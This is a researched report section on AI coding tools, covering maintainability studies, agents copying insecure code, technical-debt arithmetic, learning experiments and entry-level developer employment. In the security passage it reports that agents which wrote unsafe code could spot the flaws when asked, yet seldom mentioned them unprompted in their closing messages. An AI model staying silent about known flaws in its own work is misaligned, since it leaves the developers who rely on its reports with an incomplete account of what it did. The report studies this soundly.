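### Can the next developer work with the code?

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AI-written code is hard to maintain by asking other developers to change it. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of the resulting versions at random and extended it without AI.

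Developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who received code written without AI took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups produced code of about the same quality. Borg and his co-authors found no sign that AI had made the code harder for the next person to work on, even though it had cut the median time in the first phase by 31%.

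That isn't proof that no burden exists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and a penalty of 38 minutes on a task of about three hours would matter a great deal. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase finished, and those who gave up may have had the worst code. In the first phase, developers who preferred working with AI used it, so the two sets of code came from somewhat different people. (Borg works for CodeScene, which sells tools for measuring code quality, and the study used its score.)

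The bigger limitation is that Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024. Participants steered the work themselves, mostly with autocomplete and chatbots, and none handed the whole task to an agent. The experiment also covered only one change to one small program, so it couldn't detect damage that builds up over many changes.

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether agents' code is harder to maintain, but agents rather than people did the later work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had four agents work on programs previously changed by either people or agents. Their success rate was up to 13.1% lower on the agents' code. Pan (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran each of 1,996 tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. All ten combinations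 of agent and model did worse when building on their own changes, by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

Pan traced the penalty mainly to earlier tests that the agent's previous changes had left failing, not to code that was harder to work with. In the other experiment, many of the usual measures of maintainability did not explain the gap. The clearest signals were small changes in behaviour, such as how the program checks its input and handles errors. If that is right, later agents have the most trouble when they inherit a program that already does the wrong thing, and the extra complexity in the open-source projects may matter less than it seems, at least while agents do the maintaining. Teams can catch much of that faulty behaviour by running every old test after every change.

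### Agents copy security flaws

Early studies found security problems in AI-assisted code. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes two of them. In one, researchers gave the first version of GitHub Copilot tasks that invite common security mistakes, and about 40% of the resulting programs had exploitable flaws. In the other, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. A later test found a failure rate of 45% and no improvement in newer models, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). The same paper cites a lower rate in code that developers had published. In an analysis of 7,703 AI-written files, Python had the highest rate of any language, with detectable weaknesses in 12.1% of its files. These percentages don't show a trend, because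 tests designed to provoke mistakes produce more of them than everyday work does.

The latest evidence is *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers wrote that newer models introduce fewer flaws than older ones, but tested what happens when the existing code is already insecure. They took 20 places in widely used C and C++ programs where developers had once made a memory-handling mistake, removed the code, and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the program was safe in one version of the task and unsafe in the other. They then ran an input known to trigger the original flaw.

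All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when similar existing code was unsafe. The share of safe solutions fell by 35 percentage points on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file before writing its own code, and it included a check that the data would fit in memory only when that file had one.

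Agents could often identify the flaws in their own unsafe code when asked, but they rarely volunteered a warning. Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review unsafe code the models had just written, and they identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When asked why they had written it that way, they cited similar unsafe code about 76% of the time. Unprompted, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in its closing message for 12% of its unsafe solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

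That suggests a simple remedy: a separate review after the code is written. If 50 of 100 solutions are unsafe and a review catches 70% of them, 15 remain. The experiment didn't measure how many false alarms such reviews would raise on safe code. Instructions helped less. Asking agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap between results in safe and unsafe surrounding code but didn't close it. Asking them to follow the project's style, as many teams do, widened it.

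The experiment doesn't measure how often flaws occur in ordinary work, because the researchers chose places where they knew a dangerous mistake was possible. It also didn't test human programmers, who copy from neighbouring files too. On separate tasks, where the neighbouring programs were examples the agent didn't need, unsafe examples lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 percentage points.

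### How debt builds up, and how agents could repay it

Technical debt in agent-written code would probably start with individually sensible changes. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, describes agents' tendency to add new logic to an existing function instead of spreading it over several smaller ones. To measure this, it weights each function by its number of possible paths times the square root of its length in lines.

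The online shop's payment function has 4 paths and 25 lines, so its weight is 4 × √25 = 20. The shop then asks for six additions, such as gift cards and refunds. If an agent puts them all into the same function, adding three paths and 20 lines each time, the function ends up with 22 paths, 145 lines and a weight of about 265. If it writes six new functions like the first, the seven functions weigh 20 each, or 140 in total. Both versions can pass the same tests. But in the single-function version, anyone who changes refunds also has to understand gift cards, and a mistake in one can break the other.

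The next agent reads this function before writing anything and, as the security experiment suggests, may take it as a model. Copying then turns one shortcut into several. A simple equation shows when this gets out of hand. Let *D* be the debt, measured as hours of future extra work. Each month, new shortcuts add *a* hours, copying adds a fraction *g* of the existing debt, and cleaning up removes a fraction *r*. The following month's debt is

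*D* + *a* + *gD* − *rD*

The debt settles at *a*/(*r* − *g*) if *r* is larger than *g*, and otherwise grows without limit. If *a* is 10 hours, *g* is 3% and *r* is 5%, the debt settles at 500 hours. If agents triple the amount of new code, and the shortcuts with it, the debt settles at 1,500 hours. But if they also make cleaning up three times as fast, so that *r* is 15%, it settles at 250 hours, half the original figure. These numbers are invented, but they show why faster coding can leave a program in better or worse condition.

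There are good reasons to expect *r* to rise. Suppose tidying the payment function would take a developer 40 hours and save one hour a month. Recovering that time would take more than three years, so nobody does it. If an agent cuts the developer's part to four hours, the developer recovers the time in four months. The translations of LibJS and Bun were repayments of this kind, since both removed a language that had made certain mistakes easy. It can even make sense to wait, because a job that today's models do badly may be simple for next year's.

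Some technical debt can't safely be left for later, though. An attacker can use a security flaw long before anyone fixes it. Even a better model can't recover the reason for an old rule if the only person who knew it has left. Cleanup also produces more pull requests, which someone or something must check.

Nobody has measured *g* or *r* for a whole company. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) made a start by tracking 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 GitHub projects and checking whether the problems they introduced were still in the latest version of the code. It left architectural debt, which tends to take the most work to repair, for later research.

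The wave of bad code that some predict and the cleanup by better models that others hope for are both forecasts. They rest on opposite assumptions about whether technical debt will grow faster than teams remove it. The warning by Sun and colleagues that each flaw could become a template for the next is also a forecast, because their experiment covered a single step, not a program that agents had extended for years. Faros presents worsening quality as a measured trend, citing a rise in bugs per developer of 9% in its previous report and 54% in this one. But the two reports cover different sets of companies, and Faros warns against reading precise trends into them.

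By contrast, the fall in human review at the company with the doubling target was measured directly, though only at that company. In their tests, Sun and colleagues also directly measured the agents' tendency to copy unsafe code. The rise in complexity in open-source projects was measured too, but the harm to later developers is inferred.

Some of the missing evidence will come as AI-written code ages. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost zero before June 2025 to about 90% in April 2026, when the data end. Most of that code was only a few months old at that point, while the company's Ruby program had been in use for 14 years.

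## Skills and first jobs

Somebody will have to maintain today's AI-written code when it is as old as that company's Ruby program. Developers who direct agents well, such as Kling and Sanfilippo, learned to judge code by writing it for many years. Beginners usually start with small jobs, such as fixing a simple bug or adding a field to a form, which are among the jobs that developers in Huang and colleagues' survey were happiest to leave to agents. The conference talk *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (Allan, 2026) calls this problem the "supervision paradox", because companies need experienced people to oversee AI, but relying on AI stops juniors from gaining that experience.

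The paradox holds only if people must write code to learn how to judge it, which may not be true. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code sessions, success was linked more closely to knowledge of the task than to knowledge of programming. A person can learn how a shopping mall bills its tenants without writing code, but finding out why a program bills them wrongly may still require the ability to follow the code.

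### Learning a new library with and without AI

The best evidence on learning comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants had all used Python for over a year, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. Each participant completed two tasks with Trio. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle any that were missing.

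Half of the participants had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half had instructions and examples but no AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then, without AI, took a 14-question quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group about 65%. (Anthropic's summary of the study gives 67%, but its chart shows about 65%, which fits the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points.) A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. People with AI finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But AI did help people finish. Four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

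The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how Trio fails as well as how it works.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
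| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly better than those without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. So about half of the group learned as much as they would have without AI, and the whole gap came from the other half. The people who had the assistant deal with their errors learned the least and were also the slowest, even though they did more of the work themselves than those who had it write everything.

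These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so someone who asked how a library works might have learned it well anyway. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gives better evidence that the method matters, though in another subject. It describes a trial that randomly assigned 95 undergraduates to review construction engineering with lecture slides only, with AI, or with AI and a structured way of prompting it. In a test without AI, students who had used the structured method scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had used only slides, which puts the average student in the structured group ahead of about 80% of the slides group. Students who had used AI without the method scored almost the same as the slides group.

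Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Tamkin works there. Anthropic sells Claude, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a result that might deter customers. However, in its summary it recommends Claude Code's learning mode as a remedy. The assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Ordinary work probably differs from the experiment in ways that could make the harm to learning smaller or larger. Participants received a flat $150 and instructions to work as fast as they could, while a developer who expects to maintain the code has more reason to understand it. But using an agent takes even less effort than using a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because writing a question makes people think about the problem. *(Im)Paired Programming* tested coding agents and found that they also harmed understanding.

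The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people remembered later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students twice, immediately after the programming tasks and again later. Students with AI scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for those without. In the first test, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. In the later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Students can forget a line that ChatGPT wrote and still understand the program, but the AI group also scored lower on the retention quiz as a whole.

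### Do experienced developers lose skills?

Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that experience doesn't protect people from learning less when an AI does the work. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half had been coding for at least seven years, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on whether experienced developers lose skills they already have, such as whether someone who has written C for 20 years will forget how to find a memory fault after two years of directing agents.

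The other evidence is thin. It includes the developer who felt that AI had weakened his coding instincts, and the developers in METR's second trial who left more tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, though they may just have found the work tedious.

The loss would matter most when an agent fails. A developer who has never tracked down a fault like the one in Torvalds's graphics driver would find it harder to know when to reject an AI's conclusion that the problem can't be solved.

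### Working in unfamiliar languages

Agents also let developers work outside their training. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) tracks 5,346 developers on GitHub over 28 months and identifies the programming languages in 57 million changed files. It dates each developer's adoption of Claude Code to the first commit that named it as a co-author, then compares early adopters with later ones.

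Before adoption, developers used an average of 0.9 programming languages a month (less than one because in some months they changed no program files). The average rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption and stayed higher for months. Developers also took up 1.2 languages they had never used in the data, about four times the usual number. Developers who specialized in a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who already used many.

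Some of the increase could come from counting the agent's own commits, so Quispe and Xu removed every commit that named Claude as a co-author. About two thirds of the rise in languages remained. They treat the remaining commits as the developers' unassisted work, but a commit that doesn't name Claude can still contain AI-written code.

They are careful about what they measured, which they call "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". A Python developer can now deliver a program in Rust by directing and checking an agent, but may not be able to write it alone. Nor do the figures prove that Claude Code caused the change. A developer who has decided to write a Rust program may install the agent for that reason, and would have tried Rust anyway. (Xu works at GitHub, and Quispe was a research associate at Microsoft and GitHub.)

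This is compatible with the experiments on learning. Shen and Tamkin cite research on non-technical consultants whose new data-science abilities disappeared when they lost access to AI, which the researchers compared to taking off an exoskeleton. AI is still useful to people who keep access to it. The danger is that they may be unable to check its output properly, as with the developer who shipped a feature in Go after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Quispe and Xu assume in their own model that an agent's output is worth nothing to someone who can't specify and verify it.

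### What happened to young developers' jobs

In August 2025, economists at Stanford University reported that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Stack Overflow (2025) and many others repeated the finding.

In an update to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* published a year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The exposed jobs include customer service and all other occupations in which language models could help with many tasks. The earlier figure is the fall in the number of young software developers alone, so the two figures measure different things.

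The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

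Older workers did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by 6%, so there is no sign of AI causing mass unemployment. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in them weren't losing their jobs more often than before.

The sample includes only firms that ADP could observe every month since January 2021, and few of them have under ten employees. It therefore leaves out new companies, some of which may hire young people who use agents well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results hold when firms can enter and leave the sample, but the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

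Current vacancy figures are weaker evidence. In *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, Salivio (2026) cites a report by the job site DevITJobs that describes a squeeze on junior developers. The report covers more than 35,000 European technology listings and 15,729 survey responses. Its vacancy figures come from one site, and companies can advertise jobs they don't intend to fill soon.

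### Causes other than AI

Critics objected as soon as the first Stanford study appeared, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Many things changed in the American economy around the time ChatGPT came out. The updated study tests some of them by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and checking how much of the gap remains after an adjustment:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
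|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| How much people actually work from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, degrees and working from home together | 8.0 points (not significant) |

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 explains little of this gap, although it made borrowing expensive and gave companies a reason to hire less. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others, while construction jobs are less exposed to AI and more sensitive to rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity doesn't separate young workers from older ones, so it could miss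 an effect that falls mainly on the young.

Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed to shrink afterward. But by November 2022, exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and they then fell below it. The gap also persists when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded. That is good evidence of a change outside software, but it can't explain why young software developers lost ground, because the test leaves them out.

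A less discussed possible explanation is a change in tax law. From 2022, companies in the United States had to spread the deduction for domestic software development over five years. A company that spent $1 million on developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, which hurts young companies with little cash. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. The start of the decline fits this explanation, but the gap kept widening for a year after the rule ended. The rule also made developers of all ages more expensive, so it could explain the pattern only if companies saved money by not hiring beginners. None of the adjustments in the table tests for the effect of the tax change.

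The effect of offshoring is harder to separate from that of AI. A job that someone can do from home can often move to a cheaper country, so the adjustments for remote work test for offshoring only indirectly, and they remove little of the gap. Other countries have had their own causes. Brailsford, of the training company Code First Girls, told PoliticsHome that higher national insurance and new employment rights have made British employers wary of inexperienced technical staff.

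Young people also suffer most from any general slowdown in hiring because they don't yet have a job to keep. Since 2022, companies have hired fewer people of all ages, and fewer people have left their jobs. But hiring of young people fell more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs.

The most serious doubt concerns education. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, so young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. The adjustment may also hide part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that people acquire at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

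Timing is another reason for caution about software in particular. Coding agents reached ordinary developers in 2025, so they can't have caused the fall in young developers' employment that began in late 2022, though autocomplete and chatbots might have caused some of it. When the researchers compared workers within the same companies, the decline in jobs exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the steep fall among young software developers to "various factors". AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring since 2024, but much of the earlier fall among young developers needs another explanation.

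### Fewer programmers, or more software?

Some economists expect that as code gets cheaper, companies will need fewer programmers to produce the software they want. Others expect companies to want more software, and so more people to specify and check it. Osmani describes both possibilities in *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering* and notes that official projections still show US software jobs growing by about 15% between 2024 and 2034.

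Which is right depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose AI makes programmers *S* times as fast and the price of software falls in proportion. If a 1% fall in price raises the amount people buy by about *e*%, the number of programmers changes by a factor of

*S*^(*e* − 1)

The evidence from early 2026 supports a speedup of at most 1.5. At that speedup, the number of programmers falls by 18% if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises by 50% if *e* is 2. A larger speedup makes any gain or loss bigger, but whether jobs grow or shrink depends on *e*.

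The value of *e* probably varies widely. A company needs only one payroll system, however cheap a second would be, but it may have hundreds of small tasks that nobody found worth automating. Demirer and colleagues found that total app use was flat, which suggests that demand for consumer apps is limited, but there may be more unmet demand for the software companies build for themselves.

The first argument alone implies that employment should fall among experienced developers as well as beginners. The second implies growth, especially among people who can specify and check software. So far, the payroll data seem to partly support both, since employment in exposed jobs has risen among older workers and fallen among young ones. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to support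 their own work.

That mixture makes sense if agents replace beginners' work and make experienced workers' judgment more valuable. But the exposed jobs include many outside software, and the data don't show how much of the growth among older workers came from demand for checking AI's work. The split may also be temporary. Agents may learn to do more of the checking, or companies may run short of experienced staff and start training beginners again.

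Many engineering leaders expected fewer junior jobs even before the latest AI models were released. In a 2025 survey of more than 880 engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for technology managers, 18% expected to hire fewer junior developers over the next year and 54% expected junior jobs to decline in the long term.

Each company can save money by not training beginners, but the industry as a whole loses. A firm that trains a beginner pays for the slow early years, and a competitor may hire the person just as they become useful. If agents make it cheaper to do without beginners, more firms will leave the training to others. If a cohort has a fifth fewer developers at age 25, it will have about a fifth fewer at 35, unless people join the profession later. Osmani expects a shortage of technical leaders within five to ten years if companies stop hiring juniors altogether.

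According to a summary that Willison (2026) quoted in February, however, participants at a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks thought juniors were "more profitable than they have ever been", because AI shortens the period in which a beginner costs more than they contribute. They worried more about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals. If juniors are now more profitable, employers should be hiring more of them, but the payroll data don't show that yet.

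### What junior developers say

Many junior developers remain optimistic about their careers. BairesDev's *Dev Barometer* (2026) surveyed 1,059 junior and 510 senior developers in 77 countries in April. Among the juniors, 46% were not at all worried that AI would reduce their chances of getting a job, 46% were somewhat worried and 7% were very worried. Half agreed that AI was making the junior role less relevant by taking over entry-level tasks, yet 77% were optimistic about their own careers, and 64% said they would definitely still choose a degree in computer science or a related field.

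BairesDev is an outsourcing company, and some of its respondents may benefit when American firms send work abroad. The survey also provides no data on people who have given up on programming. Of the juniors who answered, 28% had not yet found their first developer job.

Juniors and seniors disagree most about learning. Eighty-five percent of the juniors said AI tools had improved their understanding of software development. Only 16% of the seniors said without qualification that juniors understood the code they generated, while another 57% said juniors understood it to some extent. Nearly two thirds of the seniors said that relying too much on AI without understanding was a common mistake among graduates. Both groups could be right, since a beginner can understand more than they did last year and still not understand the code they submit. Seniors have long complained about juniors, so their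 answers may be too harsh, but the juniors' own answers also give some reason for concern. When asked which activity they felt least confident doing without AI, 24% of juniors chose writing code from scratch, the most common answer.

Respondents to the Adaptavist survey, which was not limited to juniors, were more pessimistic. Nearly half said AI was making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten said it was already harming their progress, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*. Their complaints included too few chances to learn by doing and a squeeze on people in the middle of their careers. In the DevITJobs survey, by contrast, 82% of technology workers still thought learning to code was worthwhile. Most respondents already know how to code and may be reluctant to call their own training a waste. They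 may also value the skill because they often use it when an agent gets something wrong.
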